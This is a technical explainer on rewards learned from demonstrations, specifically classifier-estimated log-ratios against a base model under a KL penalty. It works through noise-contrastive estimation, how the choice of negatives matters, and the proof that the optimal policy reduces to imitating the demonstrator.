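# Log-ratio rewards against a base model under a KL penalty, and when they reduce to imitation

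## Background on demonstrations, base models and the KL penalty

To make a language model respond as a skilled person would, developers often begin by collecting examples of such responses. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on those examples directly. Alternatively, developers can train a second model to score how strongly a response resembles the examples rather than the language model's own writing. They then use this score as a reward for training the language model, subtracting a penalty as it moves away from where it started. With the most natural reward and an equally weighted penalty, the ideal result is the distribution that the examples came from, which is also the target of supervised fine-tuning.

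### Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

A language model takes a prompt x and produces a response y one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the response so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

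For a fixed prompt, a language model is a probability distribution over complete responses. Most of the theory uses only this distribution and can ignore individual tokens. Reinforcement learning calls the distribution a policy, which is why the symbol is π. The base model, π0, is the language model before any training on the examples.

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an expert's response. The expert is usually a person, but Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that a large, well-trained model can also serve as the expert. Since an expert could answer the same prompt in many ways, we can treat the expert as a distribution over responses, called the demonstration distribution, pD. The dataset is a sample from pD, but we can't look up the probability pD(y|x) of a given response y to a prompt x, at least when the expert is human.

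Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log π(y|x) over the demonstrations. This raises the probability of each token the expert wrote, given the tokens before it. Robotics and control researchers call the same procedure behavior cloning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of post-training, the model learns the format, phrasing and structure of a good answer, but it can at best become as good as the demonstrator it imitates.

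A toy case makes the quantities concrete, and it will return in later sections. There is one prompt, with three possible responses.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (π0) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Demonstrator (pD) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The base model usually writes A, while the demonstrator usually writes B or C. Before any fine-tuning, the average SFT loss is −(0.2·log 0.7 + 0.5·log 0.2 + 0.3·log 0.1), or about 1.57 with natural logarithms. Training can't bring it to zero, because the demonstrator's choice among A, B and C is unpredictable. A model that matched the demonstrator exactly would still have a loss of 1.03, so training can reduce the loss by at most 0.54.

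### Forward and reverse KL

The removable part of the loss is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution q lies from another distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) connects it to SFT by splitting the loss −log π(y|x) into −log pD(y|x) + log( pD(y|x)/π(y|x) ). Averaged over the demonstrations, the first term is the entropy of the demonstrator (the 1.03 above), which training cannot change, and the second is KL(pD‖π). Minimizing the SFT loss is therefore the same as minimizing KL(pD‖π), known as the forward KL.

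KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the arguments gives the reverse KL, KL(π‖pD), which averages over the policy's own responses instead of the demonstrator's. To see how much the swap matters, suppose a demonstrator splits nearly all the probability between two good answers, giving 0.495 to each and 0.01 to a bad answer. Compare two imperfect imitators:

| Imitator | Good answer 1 | Good answer 2 | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
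|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The broad imitator does much better on forward KL, and the narrow one does much better on reverse KL. The narrow imitator almost never gives the second good answer, which the demonstrator gives about half the time, and this adds 0.495·log 49.5 ≈ 1.93 to its forward KL. The omission has little effect on its reverse KL, which averages over the responses the imitator does write. The broad imitator gives the bad answer too often, which adds 0.30·log 30 ≈ 1.02 to its reverse KL. This is why forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. Jha and colleagues prove the mode-covering property in general. If the demonstrator puts any fixed probability on a set of responses, the forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability for that set goes to zero.

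Training with forward KL makes a model cover only the behavior that the demonstrations contain. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyzes a model that already has some old behavior and then trains only on examples of a new, entirely separate one. Keeping weight w on the old behavior adds log(1/(1−w)) to the forward KL, so the best choice is w = 0 and the model forgets. Reverse KL preserves the old behavior in this analysis. A good part of the difference comes from the target rather than the direction of the divergence, because the reverse-KL target explicitly includes the old behavior and the SFT data do not. When a fraction λ of the training data comes from the old behavior, the forward-KL optimum keeps exactly weight λ on it.

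Both divergences are zero only when π = pD, so a model flexible enough to match the demonstrator exactly has the same best solution under either. They rank imperfect imitators differently.

Forward and reverse KL always differ in what is needed to compute them. Forward KL needs samples from the demonstrator, which the dataset supplies. Reverse KL needs samples from the policy, which are easy to generate, and the value of log pD for each sample. That value is unknown, so another model has to estimate it.

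### Reward models and the KL penalty

A reward model assigns a number r(x,y) to a prompt x and response y. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard pipeline of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of responses, people mark the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. In the last stage, policy optimization, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability toward the responses that scored well.

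Maximizing the expected reward and nothing else goes wrong in a predictable way. The best policy puts all its probability on whichever response has the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it is not a matter of bad rewards or poor exploration. A perfect reward model and an exhaustive search would lead to the same place. The common remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, πref:

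J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π‖πref)

Here E_π is the average over the policy's own responses, and the KL weight β > 0 sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety.

In their pipeline, πref is the fine-tuned model. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) describes πref as often, but not necessarily, the base model, and the choice matters a great deal for rewards that come from demonstrations. The paper also lists several recent training recipes that drop the penalty (β = 0), mostly for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. The penalty has attracted more interest where the reward is learned and a policy can exploit it, as is the case for rewards learned from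 demonstrations.

### The best policy under the penalty

The objective J has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. Fix a prompt and write the KL term out as an average over the policy's responses:

J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) − β·log( π(y|x)/πref(y|x) ) ]

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model according to the reward:

π∗(y|x) = πref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ πref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

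Z(x) is there only to make the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms of this definition gives r(x,y) = β·log( π∗(y|x)/πref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x). Substitute that for r in J, and the reference model cancels:

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π∗)

The policy appears only in the last term, which is smallest, at zero, when π = π∗. So π∗ is the unique best policy.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves the result without calculus, using only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. The only condition is that Z(x) is finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper bound. Physicists know π∗ as a Boltzmann distribution. According to Dymetman, control theorists and reinforcement-learning researchers had derived it by 2010, and the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret π∗ as a Bayesian posterior,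 with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

The last form of J also shows that maximizing a reward under a KL penalty is the same as minimizing a reverse KL with π∗ as the target. SFT minimizes a forward KL with pD as the target. The two methods therefore differ in the direction of the KL, and whether they also differ in target depends entirely on the reward.

In the toy case, let the reward be 1 for response C and 0 for A and B, with the base model as the reference. With β = 1, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.60, 0.17 and 0.23. C has more than doubled from 0.10, but A is still the most likely. This policy scores J = 0.16. Staying at the base model would score 0.10, and moving all the probability to C would score 1 − log 10 ≈ −1.30, because the penalty would outweigh the reward. Lowering β to 0.25 weakens the penalty, and the best policy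 becomes roughly 0.11, 0.03 and 0.86. In both cases A stays exactly 3.5 times as likely as B, as in the base model, because A and B receive the same reward.

Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. It multiplies the formula's numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt affect the best policy, so a reward model can be off by an unknown constant on each prompt without changing that policy.

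The other feature is that π∗ gives zero probability to any response that πref gives zero probability, whatever finite reward the response has. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard result that one can sample from π∗ by drawing responses from the reference model and accepting each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper bound on the reward. In the toy case with β = 1 and r_max = 1, this keeps every C and about 37% of the A's and B's, so 23% of the accepted responses are C, as before. Because the procedure only filters the reference model's responses, it cannot produce one that the reference model never would.

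Real language models give every token some probability, so an exact zero is an idealization, but the constraint is nearly as strict in practice. A response with a reference probability of one in a trillion needs a reward lead of about 28β to become as likely as a response that the reference model gives almost every time.

### A reward with no new data

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model adds new information to training because its scores reflect people's choices between responses. This is how RLHF can go beyond imitation, which, in the terms of *What Broke & Why*, can reach anything people can demonstrate but nothing they can only judge. A reward model trained only on demonstrations also scores responses, but it learns from the demonstrator's responses and the base model's rather than from human comparisons. Ideally, it learns the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the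 demonstrator and its probability under the base model.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, explain the difficulty using information theory. They argue that passing data through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy creates none. They mainly discuss preference data but say the argument also applies to SFT. Even so, people continue to build systems that derive rewards from demonstrations, and report gains. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) derives its reward from the fine-tuned model, uses no data beyond demonstrations, and reports significant improvements over SFT on several benchmarks. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge and a policy together from reference answers, with the judge's output as the only reward.

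SFT on the same demonstrations is simpler and uses less compute, and it doesn't need a second model or sampling during training. What can a reward learned only from those demonstrations add?

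## How a classifier estimates the log-ratio, and how negatives affect it

The reward model starts out as a classifier that estimates whether a response came from the demonstrator or from the base model. Training it requires only samples from the two, so it works even though pD can't be computed. If the classifier is good enough, its raw score is the log-ratio reward. How well it can estimate the log-ratio depends largely on how much the two sets of samples overlap.

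### Training the classifier

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the prompts in the demonstration dataset, each of which already has a response from pD.
2. Have the base model write a response to each of the same prompts. These responses are the negatives.
3. Label the demonstrations 1 and the negatives 0.
4. Fit a network that gives each prompt and response a score f(x,y), by minimizing the logistic loss below.

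The logistic function turns the score into a probability, D(x,y) = σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which is the classifier's estimate that the response is a demonstration. Going the other way, f = log( D/(1−D) ), which statisticians call the logit. The loss is

L = −E_pD[ log D(x,y) ] − E_π0[ log(1 − D(x,y)) ]

The first term is large when the classifier gives demonstrations a low probability, and the second is large when it gives negatives a high one.

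To find the best classifier, suppose the network is flexible enough to choose D separately for every response. A response y then contributes −pD(y|x)·log D − π0(y|x)·log(1−D) to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives pD/D = π0/(1−D), and therefore

D∗(x,y) = pD(y|x) / ( pD(y|x) + π0(y|x) )

Dividing D∗ by 1 − D∗ cancels the denominator, which leaves

log( D∗/(1−D∗) ) = log pD(y|x) − log π0(y|x) = r(x,y)

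For the toy case from the previous section, the numbers are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator (pD) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Base model (π0) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Best classifier (D∗) | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Logit, or log-ratio reward | −1.25 | 0.92 | 1.10 |

Counting gives the same answer. In a set of 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 base samples, roughly 200 of the demonstrations and 700 of the base samples are A's, so an A is a demonstration 200 times in 900, or 22% of the time. The classifier isn't given the probabilities 0.2 and 0.7. Real responses almost never repeat, so a network can't count like this and has to infer the proportions from features that many responses share, such as length, tone or how they open.

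Even the best classifier is wrong a quarter of the time here, because the demonstrator sometimes writes A and the base model sometimes writes B or C. Its average loss is 0.56 per example, against 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. Some errors are necessary, because the ratio can't be measured unless the two sources are sometimes confused.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a classifier trained with this loss as the most common way in its field to estimate the ratio between expert and policy densities. For text, *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) uses the logit as a reward, averaged over the masked positions of a partly masked passage. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) instead uses log D as the reward. In the toy case, log D∗ is −1.50, −0.34 and −0.29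 for responses A, B and C. Their order is the same as with the logit, but the gap between B and C shrinks from 0.18 to 0.05 because log D can't rise above zero. The smaller gap makes no difference when the reward only picks the best of several candidates, but it matters in policy optimization, which depends on the size of the gaps.

### Unequal classes and pairwise losses

Base samples are cheap and demonstrations usually aren't, so a developer may want several negatives per demonstration. With ν negatives for each one, the same derivation gives D∗ = pD/(pD + ν·π0), and the logit becomes

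log pD(y|x) − log π0(y|x) − log ν

With four negatives per demonstration, the toy logits fall to −2.64, −0.47 and −0.29. The classifier now gives every response less than a 50% chance of being a demonstration. But all three logits have dropped by the same log 4 ≈ 1.39, and subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the best policy, so no correction is needed. If the reward is log D instead, adding negatives changes the differences between responses. The gap between B and C grows from 0.05 to 0.11 when ν goes from 1 to 4, and approaches the log-ratio's 0.18 as ν becomes very large.

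Step 2 requires the same prompts for the demonstrations and the negatives for a similar reason. If the prompts differed, the ideal logit would gain a term, the log-ratio of how often each prompt occurs in the two sets. That term depends only on the prompt, so in theory it is harmless. In practice, the classifier could then do well by recognizing prompts and learn less from the responses.

Developers can also reuse the training code for ordinary preference data, by treating each demonstration as the preferred response and the base sample for the same prompt as the rejected one. The usual loss for such pairs, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

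L_pair = −E[ log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ) ], with y⁺ from pD and y⁻ from π0

Consider all the pairs that contain two particular responses, y and y′. The demonstration is y with probability proportional to pD(y|x)·π0(y′|x), and y′ with probability proportional to pD(y′|x)·π0(y|x). On these pairs the loss is an ordinary logistic loss in the difference r(x,y) − r(x,y′), so the best difference is the log of the first product over the second:

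r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = log( pD(y|x)/π0(y|x) ) − log( pD(y′|x)/π0(y′|x) )

The log-ratio reward satisfies this for every pair at once, and so does the log-ratio plus any function of the prompt. In the toy case, a pair has B as the demonstration and A as the negative with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the reverse with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The log of 0.35/0.04 is 2.17, which equals the logit of B minus the logit of A.

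A more general version mixes one real sample with K noise samples and trains the model to pick out the real one. When K = 1, this is the pairwise loss. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) presents this general version as the second standard form of the method, alongside the binary one.

Unlike the pairwise loss, the binary loss determines the overall level of the reward for each prompt, which provides a check on the classifier. With equal classes, the ideal exp(r) averages 1 over the base model's samples for every prompt. In the toy case, the average is 0.7 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 1. A trained classifier whose average is far from 1 has misestimated the ratio somewhere. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) point out in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* that some classification losses recover the ratio only up to a constant factor.

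### Noise-contrastive estimation

*Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) introduced this kind of classification to solve a different problem. Many statistical models specify how likely one outcome is relative to another, but not the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For a model of images, computing that constant requires summing over every possible image. Ordinary maximum likelihood can't fit the constant as another parameter either, because raising it makes every observation more probable, without limit.

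Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) avoids computing the normalizing constant by learning it as a parameter. It trains a classifier to separate data from noise drawn from a known distribution. The classifier's logit is the model's log-density, which includes the constant as an added term, minus the log-density of the noise. If the constant is too high, the classifier misclassifies more noise as data and the loss rises. Training therefore finds the right value for the constant along with the other parameters. Gutmann and Hyvärinen used NCE to fit models of natural images.

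The longer version, Gutmann and Hyvärinen's *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012), proves that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the true log-density is the only optimum, provided the noise has positive probability wherever the data do. Where the noise has zero probability, the classifier has nothing to compare the data with. A language model used as the noise source formally satisfies this condition because it gives every token some probability, but a finite sample of negatives may not include a given response.

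In NCE, the researcher knows the noise density and builds it into the classifier, so the network only has to learn the density of the data. A reward model outputs the score directly, without evaluating π0(y|x), so it has to learn the whole ratio.

### The best noise distribution

The 2012 paper also contains the advice that most later work repeats. The noise should be easy to sample, have a computable log-density, and resemble the data in some respect, such as its covariance. The argument for resemblance is that if noise and data differ too much, the classifier can tell them apart without learning much about the data. There should also be as much noise as the computer can handle. A base model does well on all of these criteria.

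Gutmann and Hyvärinen support this with a calculation for the case where the noise has exactly the same distribution as the data and the model has no unknown normalizing constant. With ν noise samples per data point, the squared error of NCE is then 1 + 1/ν times that of maximum likelihood, which is the lowest attainable with a large sample. The error is twice that of maximum likelihood at ν = 1 and 1.1 times at ν = 10. As ν grows without limit, the extra error disappears, and so does the influence of the noise distribution.

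Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, proved that noise matching the data is not the best choice in general, although the above makes it look safe and many researchers took it to be the best. The best noise here is the distribution that gives the smallest squared error in the estimated parameters. The proof assumes that the model family contains the true distribution, the sample is large enough for asymptotic formulas to hold, and the total number of data and noise points is fixed.

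An exact answer for the general case is out of reach, so they solved it in limits. When nearly all the samples are noise, or when the noise is already an infinitesimal perturbation of the data, the best noise density is

q∗(y) ∝ pD(y) · ‖ I⁻¹ g(y) ‖

Here g(y) is the Fisher score, the gradient of the model's log-density at y with respect to its parameters, and I is the Fisher information matrix, the covariance of g. The formula starts from the data distribution and shifts probability toward points where a small change in the parameters would change the density most.

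Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance. Increasing the variance slightly raises the density in the tails and lowers it in the middle, and decreasing it does the opposite. Either way, the density stays the same exactly one standard deviation on either side of the mean. The best noise therefore has zero density at those two points, which makes it very different from a normal distribution. If the noise must also be normal, and there is as much noise as data, the best noise variance is 3.84 times that of the data.

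In the opposite limit, where nearly all the samples are data, Chehab and colleagues conjecture that the best noise is concentrated at isolated points, such as a single point √2 standard deviations from the mean when estimating the mean. Such noise violates the support condition, and they interpret the result as an approximation to where noise points should go when only a few can be used.

The choice of noise matters less in practice than the papers' titles suggest. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2023), in *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning*, show that noise matching the data distribution is optimal when the normalizing constant is the only unknown. They also concede that the gain from optimal noise over matching noise can be modest, and that optimal noise is even harder to sample than the data because its formula contains the density being estimated. They cite an earlier proof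 that the logistic loss gives the smallest asymptotic error in a broad family of classification losses, whatever the noise.

Some of this should apply to rewards for text. A negative is most informative when it resembles a plausible demonstration and small changes to the classifier would change the negative's score. Chehab and colleagues also connect such negatives to the "hard negatives" of natural language processing, which produce large gradients in a classifier.

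The optimality results don't transfer to a plain reward model, though, because they assume that the target stays fixed when the noise changes. This holds in NCE, where the classifier contains the noise density explicitly and the target is always pD. In a plain reward model, replacing the base model's samples with samples from another model q changes the ideal score to log pD − log q, which is a different reward. A developer could correct for this by adding log q − log π0, because the probabilities that language models assign to responses can be computed, but this takes an extra step. If q = pD, a reward model's ideal score is zero for every response, whereas NCE still estimates the data density, with its asymptotic variance larger by the factor 1 + 1/ν.

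The other assumptions that Chehab and colleagues make also fit poorly. A neural reward model does not belong to a small parametric family known to contain the truth. They also assume plentiful data and limited computation, but the bottleneck is often the number of demonstrations. I would not use their formula to pick negatives for a chatbot, even if one could evaluate it.

*Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (2026) notes that choosing good noise remains hard even for the problems the method was designed for. One response, conditional NCE, creates each noise sample from an observed data point, which keeps the two close.

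### Negatives that are too far from the demonstrations

Suppose every demonstration opens with a direct answer and the base model's responses almost never do. A classifier can then tell demonstrations from base model responses nearly perfectly from the first sentence alone. Its loss is close to zero, but it has learned almost nothing about the rest of the response.

The logistic loss does little to correct this. If a demonstration's true log-ratio is 20, a classifier that scores it 20 has a loss of about 0.000000002 on it, and one that scores it 10 has a loss of about 0.000045. This difference is too small to affect training much, even though a score of 10 halves the reward and underestimates the ratio by a factor of 22,000.

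Limited samples add to the error. If the demonstrator gives a response 10% of the time and the base model gives it once in a million, the true ratio is 100,000 and its log is 11.5. With 10,000 samples from each side, about 1,000 demonstrations contain the response, and there is a 99% chance that none of the negatives do. In that case the data place no upper limit on the ratio, so the estimate depends on the network's regularization or on when training stops. If one negative contains the response, the estimate is about 1,000 and its log is 6.9, still far below 11.5. Ten million negatives would contain about ten copies and give a usable estimate, but that is a thousand times as many negatives to sample.

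The same thing happens with continuous data. Let each response be a single number x, with demonstrations normally distributed around 10 and negatives around 0, both with variance 1. The true log-ratio is 10x − 50. Compare it with a classifier that reports half of that:

| | True log-ratio, 10x − 50 | Half of it, 5x − 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at x = 10 | 50 | 25 |
| Classification accuracy | 99.99997% | 99.99997% |
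| Average loss per example | about 0.000001 | about 0.000002 |

Both classifiers put the boundary at x = 5, so they are equally accurate. In a sample of 10,000 negatives and 10,000 demonstrations, the largest negative is usually near 4 and the smallest demonstration near 6. Any boundary between them separates the sample completely, so the loss keeps falling as the slope increases, even past the correct value of 10.

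Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, study this example for two normal distributions a distance R apart. The lowest possible loss shrinks roughly like exp(−R²/8), and the loss is almost flat around the optimum. They prove that gradient descent with ordinary step sizes needs a number of steps exponential in R to get close to it. Rescaling every gradient to the same length solves the problem in this example, and also replacing the logistic loss with an exponential one extends this result to a wider family of distributions.

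Better optimization can't make up for missing information, however. *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* (Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case in which NCE needs a number of samples exponential in the dimension, even though the noise follows the standard advice and has the same mean and covariance as the data. In any single dimension the two distributions are nearly indistinguishable, with an overlap of 0.99, where 1 means identical. But the overlaps multiply across dimensions, so over 1,000 dimensions the total overlap is about 0.00007.

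Long responses have the same problem, because small differences at each token add up. Rhodes and colleagues found that ratio estimates from a single classifier usually became unreliable once the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), a gap they call a density chasm. The KL divergence of a response is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so a 500-token response reaches 20 nats at 0.04 nats per token. The threshold is a rule of thumb from other kinds of data, and KL may not be quite the right measure. Chehab and colleagues show that when only the normalizing constant is unknown, the error depends on the harmonic divergence instead. Still, a base model not trained to follow instructions could easily be that far from an expert.

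High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a good reward. Wiliński and colleagues trained two classifiers, one for responses to adults and one for responses to children, to separate demonstrations by GPT-5.1 from responses by a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. The classifiers used eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. Given a random demonstration and a random model response, they scored the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. The researchers then had each classifier choose the best of 16 responses by the smaller model. Excluding ties, a judge model preferred the chosen response to a random alternative 54% of the time for adults and 63% for children. The researchers suggest that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much. They also note that choosing among them is a different kind of task, because it requires comparing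 responses from the same model to the same prompt. Policy optimization also makes that kind of comparison, and a cue that only identifies which model wrote a response doesn't help with it.

### Telescoping density-ratio estimation

Rhodes and colleagues deal with a wide gap by dividing it into narrow ones. They create a chain of intermediate distributions, which they call waymarks, running from the data p₀ to the noise pₘ. A separate classifier estimates the ratio between each distribution and the next, and the product of these ratios is the one they want:

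p₀/pₘ = (p₀/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · … · (pₘ₋₁/pₘ)

The log-ratios from each step add up to the full log-ratio. With waymarks at 2, 4, 6 and 8 between the two normal distributions above, each classifier has to separate distributions whose means are 2 apart. Its accuracy can be at most 84%, so there are plenty of errors from which to estimate the slope. The KL divergence at each step is 2 nats instead of 50. The true log-ratio at each step has a slope of 2, and the five log-ratios add up to the correct 10x − 50.

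In a one-dimensional test with a very narrow distribution and a broad one, telescoping with 100 samples gave a better estimate than a single classifier with 100,000. In another test, on correlated normal variables, it remained accurate at 80 nats in 320 dimensions. On images of handwritten digits, with simple Gaussian noise, telescoping improved the fit from about 2.0 bits per pixel to less than 1.4, while a single classifier barely improved on the noise itself. The two methods did about equally well when the noise came from a neural network already fitted to the digits, so telescoping is worth the trouble mainly when good noise is unavailable.

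Telescoping has a weakness that matters for rewards. Each classifier trains on samples near its own two waymarks, but computing the full ratio means evaluating all of them on the same input. In the example, the classifier for 0 against 2 has to give a sensible score at x = 10, where it had no training data. It does so because the true log-ratio is a straight line. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this mismatch in their experiments. They tentatively attribute this to sharing parameters between the classifiers, but say it needs more analysis. Telescoping also can't help with the one-in-a-million response if the network treats it as unrelated to everything else, because that response would still have to appear among the base model's samples when the last classifier in the chain is trained.

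Text makes it harder to create waymarks. For discrete data, the paper mixes two samples by taking some of the positions from one and the rest from the other. Doing this to two written answers would produce a text that changes course in the middle of a sentence, and a classifier could easily tell it from either original. A partly trained language model seems a more natural waymark. The fine-tuned model is one that developers often have already:

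log( pD/π0 ) = log( pD/πSFT ) + log( πSFT/π0 )

The second term needs no classifier, because both models report their probabilities. Only the first, the residual reward, remains to be estimated.

*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) uses multinomial logistic regression, a single classifier with more than two classes, instead of a chain of separate classifiers. It notes that two-class estimation remained the dominant approach.

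### Negatives that are too close to the demonstrations

Moving the negatives closer to the demonstrations improves the overlap but leaves a smaller difference for the classifier to detect. Suppose fine-tuning has brought the toy model to 0.22, 0.49 and 0.29, almost matching the demonstrator's 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With the model's samples as negatives, the ideal logits are −0.10, 0.02 and 0.03. The best possible loss is 0.6928, compared with 0.6931 for a classifier that always outputs 50%.

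Sampling error can hide differences this small. With 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 negatives, the standard error of the estimated log-ratio for A is about 0.09, nearly as large as the true value of −0.10. For B it is 0.05, more than twice the true value. If the negatives came from the original base model, the standard error for A would be similar, at 0.07, but the true value would be −1.25, so the estimate would be reliable. Halving the standard error takes four times as many demonstrations and negatives, and the additional demonstrations may not exist.

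This is compatible with the advice to keep noise close to the data. NCE estimates pD, and when the noise density is known and already close to pD, an absolute error of 0.09 in the log-ratio is an error of 0.09 in log pD, which is quite good. A reward model uses the log-ratio itself, so if the true log-ratio is smaller in magnitude than the error, the policy will be optimizing mostly estimation error.

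When a method keeps updating its negatives with samples from the policy, the ideal logit approaches zero everywhere as the policy approaches the demonstrator. Wiliński and colleagues retrain their classifier on recent policy samples because a classifier trained only against the initial policy can go on rewarding cues that no longer distinguish the policy from the demonstrator.

*ReNCE* (2026) has a similar limit when training models to reason. It treats a model's highest-scoring attempts at a problem as positives and its other attempts as negatives. As the model improves, the negatives get harder to tell apart from the positives. When every attempt earns the same score, there are no negatives, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

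## Why the optimum is the demonstration distribution

When the reward is the log-ratio, the KL weight is 1 and the reference is the base model, the best policy is the demonstration distribution, pD. One short proof substitutes the reward into the closed form for the best policy, and another rewrites the objective as a reverse KL to pD.

### Substituting the reward into the closed form

At β = 1, the best policy is the base model reweighted by exp(r). The exponential of a log-ratio is the ratio itself, so π0 cancels:

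π∗(y|x) = π0(y|x) · ( pD(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) / Z(x) = pD(y|x) / Z(x)

The probabilities in pD already sum to one, so Z(x) = 1 and π∗ = pD. In the toy case:

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (π0) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| exp(r) | 0.286 | 2.5 | 3 | |
| Product | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

The closed form requires a finite Z(x), and here that holds automatically, even if some log-ratios are enormous.

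*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes KL-regularized reinforcement learning as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward. The log-ratio reward is an exception because dividing by π0 completely removes the base policy's influence.

In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) start by requiring the best policy to equal the data distribution, then solve for the reward. They get the log-ratio plus an arbitrary constant, so no other reward has this optimum when the reward and the KL penalty have equal weight. They use this reward to improve image generators.

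*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) gave an earlier version of this result for language modeling. It trains a classifier to separate real text from a pretrained language model's samples, then multiplies the language model's probabilities by the exponential of the classifier's score. With unlimited data and a large enough classifier, the product is the distribution of real text. This method uses no reinforcement learning. Once r is exact, π0·exp(r) is already the demonstration distribution, and policy optimization only turns it into a model that can generate responses token by token.

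### Rewriting the objective as a reverse KL

For the other proof, write the reward and the penalty out as averages over the policy's responses:

J(π) = E_π[ log pD(y|x) − log π0(y|x) ] − E_π[ log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x) ]

Both brackets contain −log π0(y|x), so it cancels and leaves

J(π) = E_π[ log pD(y|x) − log π(y|x) ] = −KL(π‖pD)

This holds for every policy, not just the best one. J can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero only at π = pD. Three policies from the toy case show the two terms trading off:

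| Policy | Average reward | KL penalty | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Demonstrator | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Always C | 1.10 | 2.30 | −1.20 |

The cancellation works for any reference πref, not only the base model π0, provided the same one appears in the reward and the penalty. For example, if the reference gives A, B and C a third each, the base model has an average reward of −0.29 and a penalty of 0.30, and its J is still −0.58. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, make this point about on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and trains to minimize its reverse KL to a teacher model. They add and subtract log πref to get a log-ratio reward with an equally weighted KL penalty. They don't need a classifier to estimate the reward, because their teacher is a language model whose probabilities are available. But with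 human demonstrations, the choice of reference matters in practice, because it determines which ratio the classifier has to estimate.

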